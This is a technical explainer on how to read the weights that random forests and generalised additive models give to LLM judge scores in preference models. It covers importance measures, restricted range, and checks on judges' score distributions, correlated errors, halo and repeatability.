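# Reading judge weights from random forest and GAM preference models

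## What the preference model is and how it is built

A preference model predicts how much a person will like a piece of text, most often a chatbot's answer to a question. When the model is built on judge scores, its only inputs are a few numbers, each rating one quality of the answer, such as truthfulness or brevity. A fitted function turns these scores into a single prediction. Because the inputs are few and have names, people who build such a model tend to check which scores affect the prediction most and infer what the raters care about. Random forests and generalised additive models (GAMs), two older statistical methods, suit this purpose because each has standard ways to show how much each input affects the prediction.

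### Judges, raters and labels

The scores come from judges. A judge is usually a large language model with a rubric, a written instruction that defines the quality to score and the meaning of each number on the scale. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) includes the full rubrics for its ten judges. The truthfulness judge scores an answer from 0.0 to 4.0, to one decimal place. One demonstrably false core claim caps the score at 0.9, and the judge is supposed to ignore tone and usefulness. A separate helpfulness judge scores usefulness without considering factual accuracy.

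A rater is a person whose preferences the model must predict, or a language model simulating such a person. Raters either rate one response or choose between two, judging overall quality without a rubric for individual qualities. This overall verdict is the preference label.

The simplest way to combine several judge scores into one number is to average them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging as the default, with weights that designers set by hand or learn from preference data. A plain average treats a point from every judge as equal, but judges use their scales differently. The same paper shows that even when a judge correctly separates answers that meet a criterion from answers that fail it, the size of the gap can differ between criteria, so criteria with equal weights affect the result unequally. Faustino, a co-author of the Sprejer study,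 points out in an earlier post about the project that if the maximum score were used instead, one faulty judge that gives bad answers high scores would decide the result. Fitting a function to preference labels lets the data determine how the scores are combined.

Building the model takes four steps:

1. Collect responses, each with the prompt that produced it.
2. Run every judge on every response, so that response i has a list of K scores, sᵢ = (sᵢ₁, …, sᵢK).
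3. Obtain a preference label yᵢ for each response from a rater.
4. Choose, from some family of functions, the function f whose predictions f(sᵢ) come closest to the labels, where "closest" usually means the smallest average squared difference.

The only inputs to f are the judge scores. If the raters reacted to something that no judge measures, the model can pick it up only to the extent that it correlates with one of those scores.

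### How a tree and a forest predict

Suppose there are two judges, for truthfulness and conciseness, and six responses with labels from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Truthfulness | Conciseness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| E | 3.5 | 3.2 | 9 |
| F | 3.8 | 2.0 | 6 |

Without any judge scores, the best single guess is the mean label, 5, which gives a total squared error of 32. A regression tree splits the responses into two groups at some value of one judge's score and predicts each group's mean label. The fitting program tries every judge and every split point and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. In this example, the best split is at a truthfulness score of 2.5. Responses A, B and C fall below it and have a mean label of 3, while D, E and F fall above it and have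 a mean label of 7. This split reduces the squared error from 32 to 8, whereas the best split on conciseness, at 3.1, would reduce it only to 25.25.

The program then splits each group in the same way. Among D, E and F, a split on conciseness at 2.6 separates the two answers labelled 6 from the one labelled 9 and reduces the error by another 6. If the tree stops growing there, it predicts 3 for any answer below 2.5 on truthfulness. For answers above 2.5, it predicts 6 if conciseness is below 2.6 and 9 if it is above. Conciseness therefore adds three points to the prediction, but only for truthful answers. This is called an interaction, which means that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

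Single trees are unstable. Without response E, the tree above would lose its split on conciseness. A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, addresses this by averaging many different trees, often hundreds. Each tree grows on its own random sample of the responses, drawn with replacement, so some responses appear twice and others are missing. At each split, the program can consider only a random subset of the judges. When the subset leaves out truthfulness, the program has to split on conciseness, even though truthfulness would have given a better split. For a new response with 3.2 for truthfulness and 3.0 for conciseness, the tree above predicts 9 and a tree whose sample missed only E predicts 6, so a forest of just those two trees would predict 7.5.

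### How a GAM predicts

A GAM gives up interactions in return for a form that one can draw on paper. Its prediction is

ŷ = β₀ + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f_K(s_K),

a constant plus one curve for each judge. The curve fₖ is the judge's shape function. To get a prediction, look up each score on its own curve and add the results to the constant. If every curve is a straight line, the model is ordinary linear regression. Curves allow more than that: the step from 1 to 2 on truthfulness can be worth three points of liking and the step from 3 to 4 almost nothing. Most software builds the curves from splines, which are short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, and applies a penalty on bending whose strength the modeller chooses.

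A GAM cannot reproduce the three rules of the small tree, because it has to add the same amount for brevity whether or not the answer is truthful. How much accuracy the GAM loses as a result depends on the raters. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how evaluators turn scores on single criteria into an overall score. In academic peer review, for example, reviewers may value a paper's contribution more when the paper is also sound. They proved that for some rating rules, even ones in which a higher score never lowers the verdict, any GAM errs as badly as random guessing, up to a constant factor. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how close real raters come to that case.

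### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variance of the labels that the model predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean label. A perfect model has an R² of 1. A model that does no better than guessing the mean has 0, and a worse one has a negative value. The three-rule tree leaves a squared error of 2 out of 32, which gives 0.94. As evidence this is worthless, since the program chose the splits to fit those same six labels. A tree with six leaves would reach 1.0 and might still be badly wrong about a seventh response. Modellers therefore set some of the data aside before fitting, the held-out or test data, and compute R² there.

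In Faustino's post, the GAM had a mean squared error of 3.11 and an R² of 0.56, which together imply a label variance of about 7.1. Its predictions missed the label by 1.36 points on average.

### The main published case

Sprejer and colleagues took 2,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with answers written by language models. Their ten judges score truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity. The preference labels came from a language model playing 14 personas, including a professor, a CEO, a child, a lawyer and a privacy advocate, rather than from human raters. Each persona read the task and the answer, then rated how much it personally liked the answer with a whole number from 0 to 10. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly circular, because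 language models produced both the judge scores and the labels used to fit the preference model.

The models were fitted on 80% of the responses and tested on the other 20%, or 400. The GAM had 5 to 10 spline components per judge. The search over settings favoured fewer components and a stronger penalty, so the curves were rather simple.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
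| GAM | 0.575 |
| Linear regression baseline | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.353 |

Using ten judges clearly works better than using one. The gap of 0.003 between the neural network and the GAM is too small to be meaningful on 400 test responses, where an R² of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Unlike the GAM, the network can represent interactions, so their similar performance is weak evidence that interactions add little on these data.

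Sprejer and colleagues describe their linear baselines as regressions on the mean of the judges and on the best single judge. If the 0.544 belongs to the regression on the mean, then the rise from 0.498 to 0.544 comes from a better slope and intercept for the plain average, and the GAM gains only about 0.03 by treating the judges differently from one another. A gain that small is weak support for claims about which judges matter.

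The main text describes the baseline label as coming from one persona, drawn at random for each response, but an appendix describes it as the mean over personas. The figures in the table very probably use the random draw, because a separately reported fit to the persona mean raised the GAM's R² from 0.575 to 0.695. The model receives ten judge scores but no information about which persona gave the label, so it cannot predict the difference when two responses with identical scores get a 3 from one persona and an 8 from another. Averaging over personas removes much of that noise. The R² of 0.575 therefore partly reflects how the labels were made, and is a poor guide to how well a GAM can perform.

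This study did not fit a random forest. Faustino's post lists forests among the models to try later.

### How common the method is

Fitting a function to judge scores is now routine, and a few published systems use forests. In *HD-Eval*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 split a task such as judging summaries into a hierarchy of narrower criteria and score each text on every criterion. They then fitted four kinds of function to predict human experts' ratings from these scores, with half of the data held out. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the predictions' correlation with the human ratings was 0.505 for a single tree, 0.583 for linear regression, 0.614 for a forest and 0.617 for a small neural network. Squaring these correlations makes them roughly comparable with R², so the forest's 0.614 corresponds to about 0.38. The forest beat the single tree on all three datasets in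 the comparison, but linear regression beat the forest on one of them, a set of sentences generated from structured data, with 0.512 against 0.480.

More recently, *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score six qualities, such as clarity and urgency, in 4,210 remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations. Random forests then predicted from the six scores how people reacted. They reached an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting whether the trainee changed what they were doing, but only 0.60 for whether the trainer went on to disapprove. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. These forests are built the same way as a preference model, except that their labels are reactions rather than preferences.

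Simpler functions are common elsewhere. *PReMISE* (2026) models choices between two responses by fitting a logistic regression to the differences between their rubric scores. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses partial least squares, a form of linear regression that can handle many overlapping inputs and few labels, often fewer than 100 in this paper. One of its baselines is a model of gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble that adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. This baseline did badly, with a rank correlation below zero on two of five tasks, but it also used a different set of inputs, so the result doesn't show that trees are a worse choice. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) also uses boosted trees, but to predict how reliable each judge is.

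Few people who build preference models report only their accuracy. Liu and colleagues treat the importance of each criterion in their fitted functions as an estimate of what human experts prefer. Sprejer and colleagues present their GAM's ranking, with truthfulness near the top and harmlessness near the bottom, as revealing "which evaluation dimensions humans value most". Both are claims about people, and the evidence for both is a function fitted to the output of judges. What can such evidence show about the weight each judge carries, first in the fitted function and then in the minds of the raters?

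## Deciding what "weight" is to mean

A judge's weight in a fitted function can mean several quantities, and a judge can rank high on one and low on another. One person may use "weight" to mean how far the predicted rating moves when a response gains a point on truthfulness, while another may use it to mean whether they can switch off the truthfulness judge to save money. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes importance as a family of questions and warns against swapping one method for another, or benchmarking the two against each other, unless both target the same notion of relevance.

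The difference shows up in ordinary data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) fits a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals, with 12 inputs such as temperature and day of the week. The forest reaches an R² of 0.90 on test data. The paper then ranks the inputs in two ways, by shuffling each input and by leaving it out and refitting the forest. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data are in the top six both times, but in different orders, and neither ranking is wrong.

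### Five measures

The definitions below are of population values, which estimates approach as the number of responses grows. They do not cover how a forest or a GAM estimates those values. In the formulas, sₖ, y and f are the score, label and model as before, and vₖ is the variance of judge k's scores.

The slope is the change in the prediction when judge k's score rises by one point and every other score stays where it is:

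βₖ = ∂f/∂sₖ.

A linear model has one slope per judge. In a GAM, the slope varies along the judge's curve. A forest's predictions change in steps, so a slope only makes sense as an average over an interval.

Slope times spread is the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of the judge's scores, ignoring the sign:

|βₖ| · √vₖ.

Multiplying a judge's coefficient by the standard deviation of its scores shows how much the prediction typically moves because of ordinary variation in those scores. Many programs also divide by the standard deviation of the labels and report the result as a standardised coefficient. The divisor is the same for every judge, so it doesn't change the ranking.

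Variance explained alone is the fall in squared error when a modeller who had no judges gets judge k and nothing else. For a straight-line fit, Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, gives it as

cov(y, sₖ)² / vₖ.

Permutation importance is the rise in squared error when judge k's scores trade places among the responses and the model stays as it is:

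E[(y − f(s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, s_K))²] − E[(y − f(s))²].

Here s′ₖ is the score that judge k gave to some other response, picked at random.

Removal importance is the rise in squared error when the modeller deletes judge k and fits the best model g to the remaining scores, s₋ₖ:

min E[(y − g(s₋ₖ))²] − min E[(y − f(s))²].

This list excludes p-values, which some published rankings use, because a p-value measures the strength of the evidence for an effect rather than the size of the effect.

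### A worked example

Take three judges, for truthfulness (T), logical consistency (L) and harmlessness (H). The scores for T and L each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9, since an answer with false claims in it often contradicts itself too. H is independent of both and has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so its variance is 0.04. Raters produce labels by the rule

label = 1·T + 0·L + 2·H + noise,

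where the noise has a variance of 0.84. All the scores are Gaussian, so the best prediction from any subset of the judges is a straight-line function and the formulas hold exactly. T contributes 1² × 1 = 1.00 to the variance of the labels and H contributes 2² × 0.04 = 0.16. With the noise, the labels have a variance of 2.00. The best possible model therefore has an R² of 1.16/2.00 = 0.58, about what the GAM of Sprejer and colleagues achieved.

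| Judge | Slope | Slope × spread | Variance explained alone | Permutation importance | Removal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (T) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.19 |
| Logical consistency (L) | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (H) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The slopes come straight from the rule. Multiplying them by standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.2 gives the next column.

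The variance that each judge explains alone is its squared covariance with the label, divided by the judge's own variance. T has a covariance of 1 with the label, which gives 1²/1 = 1.00. L has no slope of its own, but its covariance of 0.9 with T gives it the same covariance with the label, so it explains 0.9²/1 = 0.81. H has a covariance of 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 with the label, which gives 0.08²/0.04 = 0.16.

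Shuffling T replaces each score with a score T′ from another response, so the prediction is off by the noise plus T − T′. T and T′ are independent and each has a variance of 1, so their difference has a variance of 2 and the squared error rises from 0.84 to 2.84. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved that permutation importance equals 2βₖ²vₖ in the Gaussian linear case. For H that is 2 × 4 × 0.04 = 0.32, and for L it is zero. They also proved that for any additive function, including a GAM, a judge's permutation importance is twice the variance of its curve's values across the responses. So when a function has no interactions, permutation importance always ranks the judges in the same order as slope times spread or, for curves, the standard deviation of the curve's values.

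When T is permanently removed, the refitted model can use L in its place. The best guess at T from L is 0.9·L, which recovers 0.81 of T's variance and misses 0.19. Grömping's general formula for two correlated inputs is βₖ²vₖ(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation, and it gives 1 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.19. No other input can replace H, so removing H loses the full 0.16, while removing L loses nothing.

H has the largest slope, twice that of T. T is more than six times as important as H by permutation importance, but the two are nearly equal by removal importance. One could therefore correctly report, for the same model, either that a point of harmlessness counts twice as much as a point of truthfulness or that truthfulness dominates.

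These figures are not shares of the explained variance, either. The permutation importance of T, 2.00, exceeds the 1.16 of variance that the complete model explains. With T shuffled, the model does worse than guessing the mean label, because its predictions still vary with truthfulness scores that belong to other responses. The removal importances add up to only 0.35. The remaining 0.81 is variance that either T or L can predict, so the model still explains it when only one of them is removed. Shapley values, covered below, divide this shared part between the two judges.

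Even the factor of 2 in permutation importance depends on the software. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) compares the versions of the measure in the main forest packages. For an additive function, the version in scikit-learn, the standard Python library, approaches 2βₖ²vₖ in the linear case, while one option in the R package randomForestSRC approaches half of that. T would come out at 2.00 in scikit-learn and at 1.00 in randomForestSRC. The factor doesn't change the order within a single ranking, but it can make raw values from two studies misleading to compare. When the function has interactions and the inputs are correlated, even the order can differ between versions.

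H's figures of 0.4, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.16 are the same number in different forms, since 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.32 is twice that. Grömping notes that the older measures of relative importance in linear regression all agree when the inputs are uncorrelated but can differ a great deal when they are not. T's and L's figures vary across the measures because T and L are correlated. H ranks low on the other measures, despite ranking first on slope, because it hardly varies.

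### Restricted range

About two-thirds of the responses in the example lie within 0.2 points of the average harmlessness score. A one-point difference in harmlessness would move the label by 2, but few pairs of responses differ by close to a point, so harmlessness explains little of the difference in their ratings. Statisticians call this narrow spread restricted range, and it shrinks every measure in the table except the slope.

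Suppose the same raters now apply the same rule to answers to prompts that testers wrote to provoke harmful replies, and the standard deviation of H rises from 0.2 to 1. The slope is still 2. Slope times spread rises to 2, the variance explained alone and the removal importance rise to 4, and permutation importance rises to 8. H now ranks first in every column, although the raters' rule has not changed. A rise in the standard deviation to only 0.22 is enough for H to overtake T on removal importance.

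King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, makes the same objection to standardised coefficients in political science. In his example, a line fitted to three points has a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. King then adds a fourth point that lies exactly on the line but far to the right. The slope stays at 0.25, while the standardised coefficient nearly doubles, because it depends on the variance of the input as well as on the relationship between the two variables. King argues that researchers usually want the relationship, or at least the two separately.

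That argument goes a little too far for preference models. If someone wants to know which judges separate the responses a chatbot actually produces, the variance of the scores is part of the answer, and a low figure for harmlessness is correct. The figure misleads when a reader takes it as a measure of how much raters mind harm, or expects it to hold for a different set of responses. Harmlessness came near the bottom of the ranking by Sprejer and colleagues. Raters who are indifferent to harm would produce that result, and so would a collection with very few harmful answers. Both explanations fit the importance figure, so anyone who reports it should also report the standard deviation of the judge's scores.

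Switching to slopes only partly solves the problem. A slope is harder to estimate when the scores vary little. With 1,600 responses, the size of the training set in that study, the slope of H in the example would have a standard error of about 0.11, against 0.02 if H had a standard deviation of 1. The estimate also comes from responses whose H scores differ by a few tenths of a point, so using it to predict the rating of a response three points less harmless assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the data.

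Market researchers have long worked with this problem in conjoint analysis, which uses buyers' choices or ratings of products with different features to infer what they value. It defines a feature's importance as the gap in utility between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of the sum of these gaps across all features. In an example from Sawtooth Software's *Interpreting Conjoint Analysis Data*, one respondent's utilities range over 40 points for brand, 20 for colour and 90 for price, which ran from $50 to $100 in the study. The importances are therefore 26.7%, 13.3% and 60%. According to the guide, price would have been less important if the study had shown a narrower range of prices. If the prices had covered only 45 points of utility, for instance, the importance of price would have dropped to 43% and that of brand would have risen to 38%, with no change in the respondent's tastes.

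Sawtooth Software also warns against computing importance from averages across respondents. If half the respondents prefer Coke and half prefer Pepsi, the average utilities are equal and brand seems not to matter. The same problem can arise in preference models that pool raters. If half the personas like short answers and half like long ones, the slope for conciseness can be close to zero even though every persona cares about length.

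Asking raters directly doesn't get around the range problem, because people tend to ignore range when they state how important something is. In decision analysis, an attribute's weight should grow with the range of outcomes on offer. Salary, for example, should weigh more when the jobs pay very differently than when they pay almost the same. In the two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), weights did not respond to range at all when participants rated importance directly. They did respond under two other methods, one based on trade-offs and one on the value of a swing from the worst level to the best, but less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found under-adjustment with two methods, though less when the weights were inferred by regression than when people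 stated ratios directly. So if raters call harmlessness the most important quality and a forest ranks it last, the two need not conflict, because the forest's figure depends on the range of the scores and the raters' statement mostly does not.

### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend stating the goal in detail before any analysis, which they say people often fail to do. For judge scores, four goals cover most cases.

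| Purpose | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a judge | Removal importance, computed again after each drop | Drop L first, at no cost |
| Keep only one judge | Variance explained alone | T is best, L is a fair substitute |
| Audit what the fitted model relies on | Permutation importance, or slope × spread | T far ahead of H, L unused |
| Predict the effect of a change in one score | Slope, or the judge's curve | One point of H is worth two of T |

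Dropping judges takes some care, because removing one can change the importance of another. T and L have removal importances of 0.19 and 0, so someone might delete both as unimportant. Their joint removal importance is 1.00, however, and deleting both would lower R² from 0.58 to 0.08. Once L is gone, the removal importance of T rises to 1.00 because T has lost its substitute. Gregorutti and colleagues studied this problem for permutation importance in forests. In their simulations, deleting the least important input, then refitting and recomputing importances before the next deletion, worked better than following a fixed list.

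Bénard and colleagues distinguish the goal of finding a small, accurate set of inputs from that of ranking every influential input for experts to study. When two influential inputs carry nearly the same information, the first goal requires dropping one of them, while the second requires keeping both because they may stand for different things in the world. A low removal importance therefore justifies dropping a judge, but it doesn't show that the quality it scores is unimportant to raters.

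Removal importance also depends on the family of functions the modeller fits. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, one input is the square of another and the label equals that square. A linear model can't fit the curve from the original input alone, so the squared input has high removal importance. A model that can fit curves makes the same predictions from the original input, so the squared input's removal importance falls to zero. Similarly, a judge with high removal importance in a linear regression may be redundant in a GAM.

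An audit examines the function itself to find which scores would change its output, including scores on unusual responses. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) describes permutation importance as the model's overall reliance on an input. Because the shuffling ignores correlation, it creates combinations of scores that rarely occur in practice. In the example, T and L differ by more than one point in about one in 40 responses before shuffling and in nearly half of them afterwards. König and colleagues count such combinations as an advantage when the purpose is safety, since they expose more of the model's mechanism, but they are a drawback for learning about raters.

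Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations in which two nearly identical inputs had no relation to the label. Their fitted linear model contained the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which almost cancel in the original data. Shuffling either input stopped the cancellation, so permutation importance marked both as relevant. This is correct about the model, and an auditor would want to know it, but it would be wrong to conclude that either input is related to the label.

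Permutation importance can also miss inputs that a model relies on. Molnar and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on 20 inputs of pure noise, and it overfitted, using many of them. On test data, none of the inputs appeared important when shuffled, because none of them helped accuracy. An auditor who wants to see everything that moves the predictions, whether or not it improves accuracy, needs a measure that doesn't use the labels, the simplest of which is slope times spread.

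The predicted effect of a change in score is the slope multiplied by the size of the change. In King's invented regression, each weekly apple saves 1.5 visits to the doctor a year and each weekly orange saves 0.25. But an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, so a dollar spent on oranges saves five visits, while a dollar spent on apples saves three. Similarly, a point of harmlessness is worth two points of truthfulness in the example, but if nearly every response is already close to the top of the harmlessness scale, few points are left to gain, and truthfulness is the better target.

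The slope also assumes that the other scores stay fixed, which seldom happens when a text is edited. L has a slope of zero, but suppose that making an answer more logical also makes it more truthful, by 0.9 points for each point of logic. Each added point of logic then raises the label by 0.9, all of it through T. If instead false claims cause the contradictions, fixing the logic without correcting the false claims doesn't raise the label. Grömping makes the general point about zero coefficients that both causal explanations lead to the same regression, and no importance measure computed from the scores and labels can distinguish them.

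An experiment can test whether improving a response's logic changes its rating. A developer could pick half of the responses at random, have an editor improve only their logic, and collect new ratings for all the responses. Because the edited half was chosen at random, any difference in average rating between the halves that is larger than chance would produce is an effect of the editing.

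## Checking the judges' scores before reading any importance

The worked example treated every score as an exact measurement of the quality in the judge's name. Real scores contain errors, and a fitted model weights a score by how well it predicts the labels, whatever the reason. A judge can get a low weight because it scores erratically, or a high one because its scores partly measure length. Before fitting anything, a modeller can check how each judge's scores are distributed, how the judges correlate, how consistent each judge's scores are when it repeats them, and whether something outside the rubrics affects several judges' scores at once.

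### The distribution of each judge's scores

A useful first check is a histogram of each judge's scores, along with the standard deviation and the number of distinct values. Language models often use only part of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the range, while two Qwen3 models put most of their scores close to 10. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), all 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores in one comparison of Thai bar-exam answers were either 3.5 or 7.5, although the scale had half-point steps and the model's written justifications were coherent. Other models avoid both ends of the scale, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found this tendency.

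Scores that bunch together produce ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score pairs of responses in which GPT-4 preferred one to the other. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Many of the remaining pairs were ties.

Some odd histograms are harmless, because a tree uses only the order of the scores and a GAM can fit a curve that undoes stretching or squeezing. Sprejer and colleagues distorted their judges' scores towards the top, bottom or middle of the scale while keeping the order of the responses. The R² of the plain average fell by up to 40%, but the GAM's stayed fairly stable. Ties are worse, because no function of the scores can separate two responses with identical scores.

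A judge that is harsh on everything does no harm either, since the model's constant absorbs the difference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 language models on 977 Brazilian exam essays and found that their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 0 to 1000 scale. Harshness does matter if it changes while the modeller is collecting scores. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, so a dataset with scores from both versions would contain variance unrelated to the responses. Using one version throughout is safest. If that isn't possible, the modeller can check for a shift by scoring the same responses with both versions. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with a probability of at least 0.86.

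When a judge's scores pile up at one value, a useful test is to have it score some responses that are plainly bad on the quality it measures. If the scores drop, the judge works and the original responses were too similar, which is the restricted range problem from the previous section. Collecting more varied responses, for example from weaker models, fixes this. If the scores stay high, the rubric needs revising. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tended to make scores more stable when the prompt changed, while changes to the scale affected how reliably the scores separated good responses from bad ones.

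### Correlations between judges

The next step is to correlate the scores of every pair of judges. Two judges' scores may correlate because the qualities they measure tend to occur together, because a general impression affects both scores, or because both judges make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from tasks with a reference answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority label. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391 across the 36 pairs.

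A formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of judges. The average of n independent quantities, each with variance v, has a variance of v/n. If the quantities have a mean correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The number of independent quantities that would give the same variance is therefore

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

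As the number of judges n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here, so adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise it above that limit. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent votes reached about 94%. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing models from different companies helped little, as the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603.

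Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, found nearly the same effective number with 21 judge configurations, made from seven models with three prompts each. The judges decided whether the text of each of 12,726 product listings supported a stated attribute, such as a colour. The mean error correlation was 0.36, which gives 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between models.

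However, this panel beat its best member by 95.2% to 92.1%, so a low effective number doesn't mean that one judge would do as well. The comparison may overstate the panel's advantage, because experts checked the reference label only in the 11% of cases where the majority vote contradicted it.

The effective number of votes also depends on how error is defined. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same three kinds of task as Kohli. They found about two effective votes when answers were scored as right or wrong, 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how well the panel reproduced the full distribution of human answers, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured how varied the models' errors were.

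Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied scoring closer to the kind preference models use. They compared three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, on seven sets of rubric ratings with ordered levels. On every set, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For ratings of assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 collection, mean agreement was 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 with people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Noisy labels or a shared tendency to score low could cause part of this gap. On Jev's most confident errors, though, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

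None of these figures can be calculated from the correlation matrix of a preference model's judges. The models in these studies answered the same question, and their errors were measured against a reference answer. Rubric judges answer different questions, so their scores can correlate without any error, as truthfulness and logical consistency did at 0.9 in the worked example. Ten judges with a mean correlation of 0.6 would have an "effective number" of 1.6, but that number measures only how much their average varies. Raters may still react to differences between the scores, which the average discards.

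You can measure shared errors by having people score a sample of responses on each judge's rubric, subtracting their scores from the judge's, and correlating these differences across judges. Kohli's estimate settled after about 200 items.

### Halo

Halo is a judge's tendency to let a general impression of a text affect the scores for its separate qualities. For example, a judge might give an elegantly written essay extra credit for its argument. The raw correlation between scores can't show how much halo there is, because people who write well often argue well too.

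*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) illustrates the ambiguity with a factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain a set of correlations. In 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, the scores for correctness, completeness and style each correlated at about 0.8 with the same factor, while safety and conciseness were nearly unrelated to it. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would answers that were mostly either good or bad all round.

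Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit tries to separate the two. Each model scored five competencies in one call, so it acted as five judges. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall level, the scorer's harshness and the difficulty of the competency, and then correlated the residuals. The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the 12 models. The residual correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.26, so the raw figures greatly overstate halo.

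In the first comparison with people, the human raters scored different essays from the models, and the models seemed to show at least as much halo. Sunkavalli then had the models score English essays on the same traits as two trained raters. On one set of essays, the models' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters. On another, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone rater on either set, and only two showed more than the other rater, both on the second set.

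Sunkavalli still considers the question open, partly because the measure is sensitive to which scorers are included. The same human raters had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the models.

Halo is a problem for a preference model even if people have just as much of it. A judge with strong halo partly measures the overall impression of a response, which is close to what the preference label records, so it can get a high weight whatever quality its rubric names.

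It helps to score each quality in a separate call, which cut the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models. If two judges remain almost interchangeable, you can average their standardised scores into one input and report one importance for the pair. This also avoids some of the instability that correlated inputs cause in rankings and GAM curves.

### Repeatability

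Run each judge again on a few hundred responses with the same prompt and settings. Its reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from stable differences between responses:

r = σ²_stable / (σ²_stable + σ²_noise).

The correlation between the two runs estimates r.

Published measurements of judges' self-agreement vary widely. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran models three times on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. Self-agreement was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Self-agreement also depended on which quality was being scored. When scoring summaries, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their scores well on coherence but poorly on fluency.

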